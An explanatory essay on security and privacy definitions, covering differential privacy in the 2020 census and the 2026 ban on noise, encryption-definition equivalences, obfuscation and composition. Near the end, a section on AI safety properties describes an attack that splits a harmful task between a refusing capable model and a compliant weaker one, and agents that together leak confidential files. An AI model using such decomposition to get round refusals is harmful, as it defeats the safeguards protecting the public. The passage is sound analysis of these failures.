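According to the privacy researcher Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Census Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful among the options that stopped the reconstruction attack, not because of its mathematical elegance. The bureau set ε to get as much accuracy as it could at an acceptable level of privacy. That helps explain the value of ε, but it also means the definition's strong promise at small ε doesn't apply to the 2020 census.

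The bureau added noise to counts for the nation, states, counties and smaller areas, down to single blocks. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the block counts added up to the totals for larger areas. The guarantee doesn't cover the states' total populations, which the bureau published exactly because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

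In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the census results listed 14 residents on a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river. The bureau responded to such cases by saying that nobody should rely on the figures for a single block, since most of the errors cancel out when blocks are combined.

Christopher Kenny and colleagues made a more serious objection in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). They tested a trial version on 2010 data and found that it tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. Random noise alone wouldn't cause this bias, but the adjustments made afterwards can. The errors also made it hard to draw districts with equal populations, which US law requires. They could still predict a voter's race from their name and address about as well as before, so they doubted that people were gaining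 much privacy.

Mark Bun and colleagues, including Dwork and Desfontaines, answered the last point in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) by pointing out that such predictions work just as well on people who never filled in the census. On accuracy, Aloni Cohen and colleagues found in *Census TopDown* (2021) that the errors were much smaller for whole districts than for the blocks inside them. The bureau also compromised, raising its total ε from 12.2 in the trial version to 19.61 in the final one.

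In 2024 Kenny and colleagues found that the final system was about as accurate as the record swapping used in 2010. Its errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, although they could be substantial in places with few people. The critics had found a real fault in the trial version, but their own later work doesn't support the claim that differential privacy ruined the 2020 data. Desfontaines thinks part of the anger arose because the bureau was now open about the errors, so researchers could no longer ignore them.

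### The ban on noise

The Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, has since banned the method. Its order DAO 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on June 4 and forbids "noise infusion" in any statistics that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The two agencies should instead prefer "coarsening", which means rounding figures, giving ranges or merging groups. As a last resort, they may withhold figures.

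Under the order, accuracy is the department's primary objective. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The bureau counts record swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so it can't go back to the system it used in 2010. The order doesn't override the law that requires the bureau to keep people's answers confidential.

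Differential privacy requires randomness, so the order rules out both the definition and the bureau's way of meeting it. The order also doesn't guarantee more accurate figures, as APDU, an association of data users, points out in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). Rounding a single count to the nearest ten causes an average error of 2.5, compared with 1 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. But rounding does let readers know the largest possible error.

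In their protest of July 2, Dwork and her co-signers argued that the order would lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. They borrowed an example from Nathan Goldschlag about brewery jobs in a small county. If the county has two breweries and the bureau publishes the total, each owner can subtract their own staff to learn how many people the other employs. If the bureau withholds such totals, someone who wants to open a brewery can't find out how big the market is. Merging groups doesn't reliably protect the data either, as their example of the four companies and five totals showed. They wrote that statistical agencies started adding noise because users wanted more local detail than the older methods could safely provide.

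Dwork and her co-signers also called the order political. They wrote that the department had bypassed legally required procedures. They cited a complaint by a think tank founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census.

The most visible effect so far has been delay. The bureau normally publishes one-year figures from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of jobs, incomes and housing, in early September, but in August it postponed them indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that this was a direct result of the order. At a conference on August 2, the bureau's leaders had said that they weren't discontinuing any data products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026).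 But they conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026).

The figures came out on October 29. CTData, a Connecticut data organization, compared a sample of the more detailed tables with those of the previous four years. Its report, *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), found no conclusive evidence of a systematic loss of detail. That result is better than many critics had feared, but these figures are an easy case. The one-year figures cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few tables, and the bureau is moving the survey to the new rules gradually, with a 2029 deadline. It may also keep using internal files to which it had already added noise. A comparison of table sizes can't show whether the people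 in the tables have become easier to identify.

Smaller places will be a harder test. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, according to APDU. The survey's five-year figures cover such places, and on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. Schneider (2026) reports in *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* that in November Trump appointees pushed out the head of the survey, who had worked at the bureau for more than 35 years. An unnamed source described friction over the delay that the order had caused.

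The bureau is also going back to withholding figures in its Quarterly Financial Report and is looking for an alternative to the noise in County Business Patterns, which counts employers and their staff by industry and place. It had planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census, but now intends to publish trial data for that census under the new rules in mid-2027 and ask for public comment.

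## How can anyone tell that a security definition is the right one?

Cryptographers can prove that a cipher satisfies a definition of security, but not that the definition captures what people mean by "secure", because the everyday word has no exact meaning to compare it with. Some definitions, such as "Eve can't compute the key", are plainly wrong, but evidence that a definition is right is harder to find.

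Logicians had the same problem in the 1930s, when they wanted to say exactly which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church based his definition on a notation for functions, and Alan Turing based his on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. These definitions and a third by Kurt Gödel turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The claim that they capture the informal idea is called the Church-Turing thesis, and their agreement is one of the main reasons to believe it. Definitions that look so different would probably not agree if each depended on its author's taste. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, since rival definitions of fairness contradict each other.

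Gödel knew that his definition matched Church's, but he accepted the thesis only after Turing analysed what a person can do with pencil and paper.

### A third definition of secure encryption

Goldwasser and Micali had given two definitions of secure encryption, semantic security and indistinguishability. In 1982 Andrew Yao proposed a third, based on compression. In his definition, Alice wants to send Bob a long series of messages using as few bits as possible. Both have the ciphertexts of those messages, but neither has the private key. If the ciphertexts revealed anything useful about the messages, Alice could leave that information out and send fewer bits. The cipher is secure by Yao's definition if the ciphertexts save her only a negligible number of bits per message.

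Micali, Rackoff and Sloan (1987), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems*, proved the three definitions equivalent and took this as evidence that they had found the right notion of security. Researchers had already proved several protocols secure under one definition without knowing whether those proofs held under the others, and the equivalence showed that they did.

Charles Rackoff's proof that Yao's definition implies indistinguishability shows how such different ideas can be connected. Suppose a cipher is not indistinguishable, and Eve has a program that correctly guesses 60% of the time whether a ciphertext encrypts m₀ or m₁. Alice wants to tell Bob a series of 1,000 messages, each of which is m₀ or m₁ with equal probability. If Bob doesn't have the ciphertexts, she must send him 1,000 bits. If he does, she can send only 999, using one bit for each pair of neighbouring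 messages to indicate whether they are the same. This leaves two possible series, and Bob can almost always pick the right one by running Eve's program on all the ciphertexts and choosing the series that matches more of its guesses.

Bob now has two candidates for the series, one with every m₀ and m₁ swapped relative to the other. He runs Eve's program on all 1,000 ciphertexts and picks the candidate that matches more of its answers. The true series should match about 600 of them, and the chance that the wrong one matches at least as many is less than one in 100 million. Alice has saved one bit in a thousand, which is small but not negligible in the technical sense, so the cipher fails Yao's definition.

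### From two messages to every fact about every message

Semantic security easily implies indistinguishability. Suppose Eve can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁, and Alice sends one of the two messages at random. Eve can then identify the message from its ciphertext more often than by guessing, which semantic security rules out.

The other direction is more surprising, because the game involves only two messages while semantic security covers every fact about every kind of message. Dodis and Ruhl have a short proof. Suppose half of Alice's messages mention a date, and Eve has a program that looks at a ciphertext and says correctly, 60% of the time, whether the message mentions one. Without the ciphertext, nobody could be right more than 50% of the time. Eve can use the program to win the game:

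1. She draws two messages, m₀ and m₁, independently from the messages Alice might send, and gives them to the referee.
2. She runs the program on the ciphertext she gets back.
3. If the program's answer is true of only one of the two messages, she names that one. Otherwise she tosses a coin.

Suppose the referee encrypted m₀. The program's answer is true of m₀ 60% of the time, but it is true of m₁ only 50% of the time, whatever the program does, because m₁ had no influence on the ciphertext. The answer is therefore true of m₀ alone in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and of m₁ alone in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the remaining 50% she tosses a coin and is right half the time. She wins 30% + 25% = 55% of games, which no efficient adversary can do if the cipher is indistinguishable.

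In step 3 Eve has to check whether a message has the property. Dodis and Ruhl therefore considered only facts that an efficient program can verify, whereas Goldwasser and Micali had allowed any fact. The restriction is unnecessary if the fact doesn't depend on the key. Some pair of messages must give Eve at least her average success rate, and her program can include the right answers for that pair, though it may then have to differ for each key length.

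### The original definitions were not equivalent

*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) states that the three definitions were not equivalent as Goldwasser, Micali and Yao first wrote them. The 1987 abstract leaves this out.

Goldwasser and Micali had let the cipher's designer know in advance how likely each message was. Sloan imagined a cipher that exploits this. If the messages will be random n-bit strings, it encrypts them all properly except all zeros and all ones, which it sends unencrypted. Eve can tell those two apart, so the cipher isn't indistinguishable. But if n is 128, they turn up on average once in 2¹²⁷ messages, too rarely to help her learn anything about a typical message. The cipher is still semantically secure, and it also meets Yao's definition.

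Sloan fixed this by requiring one cipher to be secure for every distribution of messages, including one in which Alice sends only those two strings. He also changed Yao's definition to allow Alice and Bob a different program for each key length, with suitable random bits already written into it. He did this because ciphertexts contain random bits, and having the same random bits might help Alice and Bob compress messages even if the bits reveal nothing.

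He gave a practical and a theoretical reason for the repair to Goldwasser and Micali's definitions. Cryptographers normally try to protect every kind of message, and Goldwasser and Micali's own cipher already did. The repair also made the three definitions equivalent. This theoretical reason is circular if the equivalence is then used to show that the definitions are right. People can make many definitions agree if they keep adjusting them, whereas Church and Turing hadn't adjusted theirs to fit each other.

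The practical reason is still enough by itself, because nobody would want a cipher that leaves some messages unencrypted, however rare its designer expects them to be. The equivalence would be stronger evidence if no repairs had been needed, but trying to prove it exposed a fault in the original definition of semantic security.

### More access, more definitions

All three definitions assume that Eve only listens. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) asked what happens when she can also get ciphertexts decrypted. They considered three kinds of attack: Eve gets no decryptions, gets them only before she receives the challenge, or gets them both before and after. People call the second kind a "lunchtime attack", as if she had used Bob's computer while he was out.

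They combined each attack with each of two goals, indistinguishability and *non-malleability*. Non-malleability means that Eve can't turn a ciphertext into another whose message is meaningfully related to the original message. For every pair of the six resulting definitions, they either proved that one implies the other or built a scheme that satisfies one and not the other.

Under the strongest attack, the two goals are equivalent. If Eve can alter a ciphertext in a predictable way, she can have the altered version decrypted and undo the change to recover the original message. With Goldwasser and Micali's cipher, for instance, she could flip the hidden bit, ask for a decryption and flip the answer back.

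Under the weaker attacks, a cipher can hide messages and still be malleable. Suppose Alice sends an encryption of her message followed by an encryption of the same message with every bit flipped, and Bob reads only the first half. If the underlying encryption withstands a lunchtime attack, Eve learns nothing about the message from the two halves. But she can swap them, and Bob will read the flipped message.

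Indistinguishability under the strongest attack implies the other five definitions, and Bellare and colleagues recommended it partly for that reason. Something very close to this attack happens in protocols for agreeing on session keys, though they conceded that it looks artificial, since it's hard to see how Eve could get every ciphertext decrypted except the one she cares about. Designers are also less likely to make mistakes when they use a cipher that withstands the attack.

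Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, later complicated the map by distinguishing definitions by how many decryptions Eve gets before and after the challenge. They found that no number of requests after the challenge can replace one before it, or vice versa, so each additional request makes the definition strictly stronger. Computability is much less sensitive to such details, since adding a second tape to a Turing machine may make it faster but doesn't change what it can compute.

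### Differential privacy as a statistical test

Differential privacy can also be put in other terms. In one version, Eve uses a statistical test on the published output to decide whether Tom's record is in the data. The test gives a false alarm if it detects him when he isn't there, and a miss if it fails to detect him when he is. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that an algorithm is ε-differentially private exactly when every such test, for every two datasets that differ in one record, satisfies

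false alarm rate + eᵋ × miss rate ≥ 1 and eᵋ × false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1.

With ε = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the second condition means that the miss rate is at least 1 − 2.718 × 0.05 = 86.4%. Eve therefore detects Tom at most 13.6% of the time, compared with 5% if she ignored the data and raised the alarm at random. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) calculates limits of 5.5% for ε = 0.1, 37% for ε = 2 and 98% for ε = 4 at the same false alarm rate.

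They also analysed the noise that the Census Bureau added to the 2020 redistricting data. An attacker who accepts 5% false alarms could detect a change in one person's record at most 74% of the time. That is a weak guarantee, but someone who knew only the published ε of 17.14 would put the limit at practically 100%.

This version is useful for checking software. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes privacy auditing, in which researchers run an algorithm many times on two chosen datasets and measure how well an attack can tell them apart. If a test with 5% false alarms detected Tom 20% of the time, the algorithm's ε would have to be at least ln 4, or about 1.4, even if its designers had claimed a lower value.

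However, this equivalence is weaker evidence that the definition is right than the equivalence for encryption, because it nearly restates the definition. The original definition covers every set S of possible outputs, and each S already defines a test that raises the alarm if the output is in S.

In the Bayesian version, Kifer and colleagues compare what Eve believes about Tom after a release with what she would have believed if someone had replaced his record before the analysis. Suppose the other participants' records are enough to convince her that Tom, as a smoker, has a 20% risk of some disease. That doesn't count against the release. The limit on her odds is the same as before, so with ε = 1, including his record can raise her estimate to at most about 40%.

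Even if these versions all agree, differential privacy has many definitions. In *SoK*, Desfontaines and Pejó (2019) counted about 225 that researchers had presented as new. Some researchers had unknowingly reinvented each other's definitions under different names, and others had used the same name for different definitions.

Desfontaines and Pejó sorted the variants by which part of the original promise they change. Some only describe Eve's knowledge differently, as the two versions above do, and these are often equivalent to the original. Others limit her computing time or background knowledge, or protect a household instead of a person, and these usually give a different guarantee. So most of the 225 variants are not competing definitions of the same guarantee. Desfontaines and Pejó found that people rarely use the variants that limit Eve's background knowledge, probably because they guarantee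 nothing if she knows more than their designers assumed.

### A natural definition that no program can meet

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. A company could sell an obfuscated program without revealing its method. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested creating public-key encryption by obfuscating a program that encrypts with a secret key and then publishing it.

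The obvious definition resembles semantic security. Whatever someone can efficiently compute from the scrambled code, they could also have computed by running the program on inputs of their choice, without seeing the code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. The idea is easiest to see with two programs that share two long, random, secret numbers, a and b:

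- The first program outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- The second takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the code of both can feed the first program to the second and get a 1. Scrambling doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled program still has to behave like the original. Someone who can only run the programs has practically no chance of guessing a, so they will see only zeros and can't tell the first program from one that always outputs 0. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs doesn't. With more work, Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one.

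Their result doesn't depend on the exact wording of the definition. It holds even if the method has unlimited time, needs to hide only one bit and may produce programs that occasionally make mistakes. They also built secure encryption schemes whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with it, so Diffie and Hellman's suggestion can't work for every cipher. A definition can therefore be natural and robust to rewording but still impossible to meet, much like Dalenius's standard for published statistics.

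The programs in the proof are contrived, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding the workings of many useful ones. Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions, including *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which requires only that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions. For encryption, requiring that Eve do no better than someone without the ciphertext is equivalent to requiring that she can't tell two ciphertexts apart. The corresponding definitions of obfuscation aren't equivalent, because the first can't be met for all programs and the second can under those assumptions.

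### The wrong adversary

When several definitions are equivalent, the concept they define doesn't depend on how any one author phrased it. But they may all be wrong in the same way about what a real attacker can do. All three early definitions of secure encryption assume that Eve learns nothing from Bob's decryptions, so none of them covers Bleichenbacher's attack, which used servers' error messages.

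Sloan noticed another gap. If Bob publishes his key in advance, someone could later encrypt a message that depends on the private key, or even the private key itself. The definitions for this setting cover only messages that an efficient program could find from the public key. Sloan proved that all three definitions are equivalent in this setting too, but they don't guarantee that Bob's private key stays secret if he encrypts it.

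This could go wrong if Goldwasser and Micali's cipher had an added rule that the program sends the message unencrypted when it is a prime factor of N. The cipher would still satisfy all three definitions, because Eve would have to factor N to find such a message. But if Bob encrypted a backup of his own files, one of which contained the factors of N, anyone who got the backup could read his private key.

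## What happens to a guarantee when systems are combined or results reused?

Most of the security games so far involve one ciphertext, one proof or one release of statistics. In practice, Bob may use the same key for years, and Tom's employer, his hospital and the census all hold data about him. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many of its staff are being treated for cancer. The count alone identifies nobody, but if it rises from 12 to 13 on the day Tom takes time off for a medical appointment, the employer can guess that he is the new patient.

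A guarantee that covers each count only on its own doesn't help Tom here. He needs to know what happens to the guarantee when someone reuses a result or combines it with others.

### Reusing one result

Suppose a hospital publishes the output of an ε-differentially private algorithm M. Eve can link the output to the voter roll, feed it to a language model or keep it until someone invents a better attack. None of this weakens the guarantee, because it is all *post-processing*, meaning computation that doesn't use the original records again.

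The proof takes a few lines. Let A be Eve's program and T any set of conclusions it might reach. Let S be the set of published outputs that lead A to a conclusion in T. Then A's conclusion is in T exactly when M's output is in S, so

Pr[A(M(D)) is in T] = Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) is in S] = eᵋ × Pr[A(M(D′)) is in T].

If A makes random choices, the same argument works for each possible outcome of those choices, and so for the average over them. The proof works because the definition covers every set of outputs, including sets that only Eve's program would pick out. The result also helps publishers such as the Census Bureau, which could replace negative counts in its noisy tables without any further privacy loss.

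### Adding up privacy losses

Now suppose the employer gets two noisy counts, y₁ and y₂, from algorithms with privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂ that draw their noise independently. The probability of seeing both counts is the product of their separate probabilities. Replacing D′ with D changes the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

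The privacy losses add up, a rule called *basic composition*. It holds even if Eve chooses the second analysis after seeing the first result, because the second limit applies to whichever analysis she picks. If each cancer count has ε = 0.5, the noise in each has an average size of 2, enough to hide a rise from 12 to 13.

Steinke shows that simple addition can't be improved without changing the definition. Suppose an office publishes 100 counts that all include Tom, and the noise in every one is positive. Each count is then eᵋ times as likely as it would be if Tom were left out, and all 100 together are e to the power 100ε times as likely. But the chance that the noise is positive all 100 times is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰.

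Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* (2010), got a better bound by ignoring such unlikely events. Their *advanced composition* theorem allows a small failure probability δ. For k analyses that are each ε-differentially private, the total privacy loss is then at most

√(2k ln(1/δ)) × ε + kε(eᵋ − 1).

| Analyses | ε of each | Total by simple addition | Total by the advanced theorem, δ = one in a million |
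|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

The total grows more slowly because the results don't all shift the evidence about Tom in the same direction. A single result can shift it by up to 0.1 either way, but the average shift towards the truth is at most 0.1 × (e^0.1 − 1), or about 0.0105. Over 100 analyses, these averages add up to at most about 1.05. The rest of the shift is due to chance and largely cancels out, typically contributing no more than about 0.1 × √100 = 1. The theorem allows for 5.26 times that, so the total is 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3.

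With fewer than 35 analyses at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives the better limit. Kairouz and colleagues later found the exact limit, which is about 4.8 for the 100 analyses in the table.

The theorem helps most with many statistics. For 10,000 counts with a total ε of 1, adding up the ε values requires noise with an average size of 10,000 in each count. The advanced theorem reduces this to about 540. But it doesn't make a large privacy loss small. With a total ε of 6.3, Eve's 1% suspicion about Tom could still rise to about 85%.

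Dwork and colleagues proved their theorem for a game that covers all the private analyses of Tom's data during his life. In each round, the adversary chooses a private analysis and two datasets, one with Tom's real record and one with junk in its place. The referee uses either the real record in every round or the junk in every round, and the adversary has to say which. The datasets can come from different organizations, which don't need to know about each other, but somebody has to keep the total privacy loss small. If 100 organizations each publish statistics about Tom with ε = 1, the theorems guarantee him almost no protection.

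### One patient, two hospitals

K-anonymity has no such rule for adding up losses. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagined two hospitals in the same city that each publish a k-anonymous table. An employer knows that one of its staff is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and recently visited both. In each table, only one group fits her:

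| Table | Group that fits | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, 4-anonymous | ZIP 130**, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection, viral infection |
| Second hospital, 6-anonymous | ZIP 130**, under 35 | AIDS, tuberculosis, tuberculosis, flu, cancer, cancer |

The only condition on both lists is AIDS, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each hospital followed the rule, and each group contains several conditions, as ℓ-diversity requires, but two such lists can still have only one condition in common.

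Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two sets of real census records, with occupation as the secret. They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, and made each sample 5-anonymous. The attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other, which listed many more occupations. Adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, and it made the tables much less useful. In one set, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 with ℓ-diversity and nearly 1,300 with t-closeness.

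These rules weren't designed for independent releases, as Ganta and colleagues acknowledge. But a hospital can't know what every other hospital will publish about its patients, and with differential privacy it doesn't need to. If another hospital publishes a badly protected table, that table is more auxiliary information, and the first hospital's release still changes Eve's odds by a factor of at most eᵋ.

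### Proofs in sequence and in parallel

Alice may give Bob many zero-knowledge proofs, and he might use what he sees in one to cheat in the next. The modern definition accounts for this by requiring the simulator to work whatever Bob already knows (the h in the formula). The original 1985 definition left h out. In *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that the 1985 definition accepts a protocol that is safe to run once but not twice.

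The protocol uses a set of passwords that look like random strings. Alice, who has unlimited computing time, can recognize them, but no efficient program can find one.

1. Bob sends Alice a random string.
2. If it is a password, she tells him a secret that he couldn't compute himself.
3. If it isn't, she sends him a password.

In the first run, Bob has almost no chance of guessing a password. Alice sends him one, but it looks random to him, so a simulator can imitate her by sending any random string. In the second run, he sends the password back and learns the secret.

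This protocol fails the modern definition, because h could include a password from the start. The modern definition also makes it safe to run proofs one after another. To simulate two proofs, we simulate the first, add the result to h and simulate the second from there. By a hybrid argument, the total error stays negligible. *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009) shows that even protocols meeting only the old definition still meet it when run any fixed number of times on the same statement, if Alice, too, is limited to efficient programs.

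Running proofs at the same time can fail even under the modern definition. Goldreich and Krawczyk gave Alice a huge number of numbered password sets, so many that Bob can't have a password for each, and described two protocols:

- In the first, Alice names a set at random and Bob sends her a string. If it belongs to that set, she tells him the secret.
- In the second, Bob names a set and Alice sends him a password from it.

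Each protocol is zero-knowledge by itself. Running them one after the other, in either order, is also safe, because Bob gets the password either before he knows which set he will need or too late to use it. But if both run at once and Alice names set 812 in the first protocol, Bob can ask for a password from that set in the second, send it back in the first and learn the secret.

This matters because running the many rounds of the colouring proof in parallel would save time. With 1,000 parallel rounds on a graph with 100 edges, the simulator would have to guess all of Bob's choices at once, with a one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ chance of being right. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that even a cleverer simulator would fail if it could only run Bob's program without looking inside, unless an efficient program could solve such puzzles without Alice. Their result rules out the usual way of proving the parallel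 version safe, but doesn't show that it leaks anything. Other protocols need only five messages, under a somewhat stronger assumption.

### Safe in any surroundings

On the internet, a protocol may run alongside thousands of others, and an attacker may have designed some of them to interfere with it. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed a definition of security that covers all such settings.

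It starts with an *ideal functionality*, an imagined trusted party that does exactly the intended task. For the locked boxes in the colouring proof, the trusted party would take a colour from Alice, tell Bob only that she has chosen one, and reveal it when she asks. A real protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, a simulator can achieve the same effect against the trusted party. The effect counts as the same if no efficient program can tell the real protocol under attack from the trusted party and simulator. This program, called the *environment*, represents everything else on the network. It chooses the participants' inputs, sees their outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout.

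Designers can then work in modules. Someone building an online auction can prove it secure with trusted parties in place of its components, then replace each trusted party with a real protocol. If a replacement made a noticeable difference, the rest of the auction could act as an environment that distinguishes the protocol from the trusted party, and by assumption no such environment exists.

Meeting this definition requires some extra setup. In the colouring proof, the simulator could return Bob's program to an earlier state, but it can't do this to an environment that is communicating with the attacker as the protocol runs. Without that advantage, any method a simulator could use to fake a locked box would also work for a cheating Alice. In 2001 Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two parties can't build locked boxes that meet this definition without outside help.

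One kind of help is a random string that someone trustworthy publishes for everybody. The simulator makes up its own string and can hide a trapdoor in it, whereas a cheating Alice has to use the published one. In *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) showed that with this setup and standard assumptions, participants can carry out practically any joint computation securely, however many of them the attacker controls. But whoever generates the published string could hide a trapdoor in it too. In *New Notions of Security*, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) avoided trusted setup by changing the definition to give attackers and simulators some computing power beyond that of efficient programs.

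### Should every privacy definition have these properties?

Kifer and Lin (2010), in *Towards an axiomatization of statistical privacy and utility*, proposed using such properties as axioms for privacy definitions. They treat a privacy definition as a list of acceptable algorithms. Their first axiom is that an acceptable algorithm stays acceptable if someone post-processes its output. Their second is that tossing a coin to choose between two acceptable algorithms is also acceptable, as long as the coin doesn't depend on the data.

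K-anonymity fails the first axiom. If a publisher takes a k-anonymous table and replaces every age and ZIP code with a random number, the table reveals less than before. But every row is now unique, so the table is no longer k-anonymous.

In the longer *An Axiomatic View of Statistical Privacy and Utility* (2012), Kifer and Lin show that a plausible variant of differential privacy fails too. This variant requires the usual limit to hold for all outputs except some "bad" ones, which may appear only rarely. Take a limit of a factor of 2 and an algorithm with these probabilities:

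| Output | Without Tom's disease | With Tom's disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

Only C and D break the limit, and each has a probability of at most 1%. Suppose someone relabels both B and D as "E". The probability of E is 0.10 without the disease and 0.21 with it. That ratio of 2.1 breaks the limit, and E can appear up to 21% of the time, so the algorithm no longer meets the definition, even though relabeling gives nobody new information about Tom. The standard version with δ doesn't have this problem.

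The axioms are only a minimum. A definition that accepts every algorithm, even one that publishes all the records, satisfies both. Neither axiom requires a guarantee to hold under composition, so a definition could satisfy both and still allow the two-hospital attack.

The first axiom is also too strict for cryptography because it doesn't limit computing time. Decryption counts as post-processing, so a definition that allowed publishing an encrypted database would also have to allow publishing the database itself. Semantic security is preserved only under post-processing that is efficient and doesn't use the private key.

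### Testing a safety property for AI

These results suggest questions to ask about any proposed safety property for AI systems:

- Does it still hold after someone edits the system's output or feeds it to another program?
- How quickly does it weaken with repeated use?
- Does it hold when the user also has other systems, including unsafe ones?
- Does it hold when several systems interact while they run?

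Repeated use is a problem for any property that allows a fixed rate of failure. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million answers will give about 1,000 in a billion. If the probability of failure in each use is negligible, the probability of any failure over a polynomial number of uses is also negligible.

Companies often train models to refuse harmful requests and then test each model separately. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that this isn't enough. They described misuse as a game in which the adversary can query several models in turn and wins by obtaining a harmful output. The adversary combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that complied with them, and used the capable model only for harmless parts of the task. When the task was to write insecure code, the best-known pairing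 succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

The capable model never broke its rule in these experiments. The rule covers what a model writes but not what people can do with the output afterwards, so it fails under post-processing. The exact rates are less certain, since the capable model in that pairing had also written the programming tasks, another language model judged the results, and all of these models are now old. But success generally rose when either model was stronger, so newer models wouldn't remove the problem.

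Combined systems can also fail without an adversary. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when language models deliberate in turn, changing their order can greatly change the result, and early mistakes can spread to the others. The paper concludes that the pattern of interaction matters more than the individual models, but these failures are not enough to establish that.

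In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) find that AI agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will ever run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. For example, an agent might run some harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, run the dangerous one. Predicting what this agent will do means predicting whether the first program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program. A developer can still build a particular agent that is provably safe, such as one that can run only a few fixed programs.

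Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a deliberately minimal example of this. Suppose one agent can read confidential files but can't send anything, and another can send messages but can't read the files. Together they can leak a file. Spera says security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Spera also works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the paper's method. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. That suggests such dependencies are common, though not that they are usually dangerous.

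Spera's method checks the whole group instead of each agent separately. It starts with all the agents' capabilities, adds any others that these make possible together, and repeats until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly, but only if someone has listed every way capabilities can combine. Making that list is difficult for agents that can write and run their own programs.

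## How do systems with security proofs still get broken?

A security proof usually shows that if a certain problem is hard, then no efficient adversary can win a certain game against a certain scheme. This protects Alice only if the problem is hard, the proof has no mistakes, her software matches the scheme in the proof, and her key is long enough. Many proofs also replace part of the scheme with an idealized version that nobody can build. And the game has to include whatever real attackers can do, such as Bleichenbacher's use of error messages.

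### A hard problem that turned out to be easy

SIKE was a key-agreement method that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. They built it from SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. According to a SIKE (2018) presentation, they applied a general transformation that adds chosen-ciphertext security, much as ML-KEM's designers did. On July 5, 2022, the US standards institute NIST moved SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards. Less than four weeks later, two researchers in Belgium posted an attack that recovers one party's secret key.

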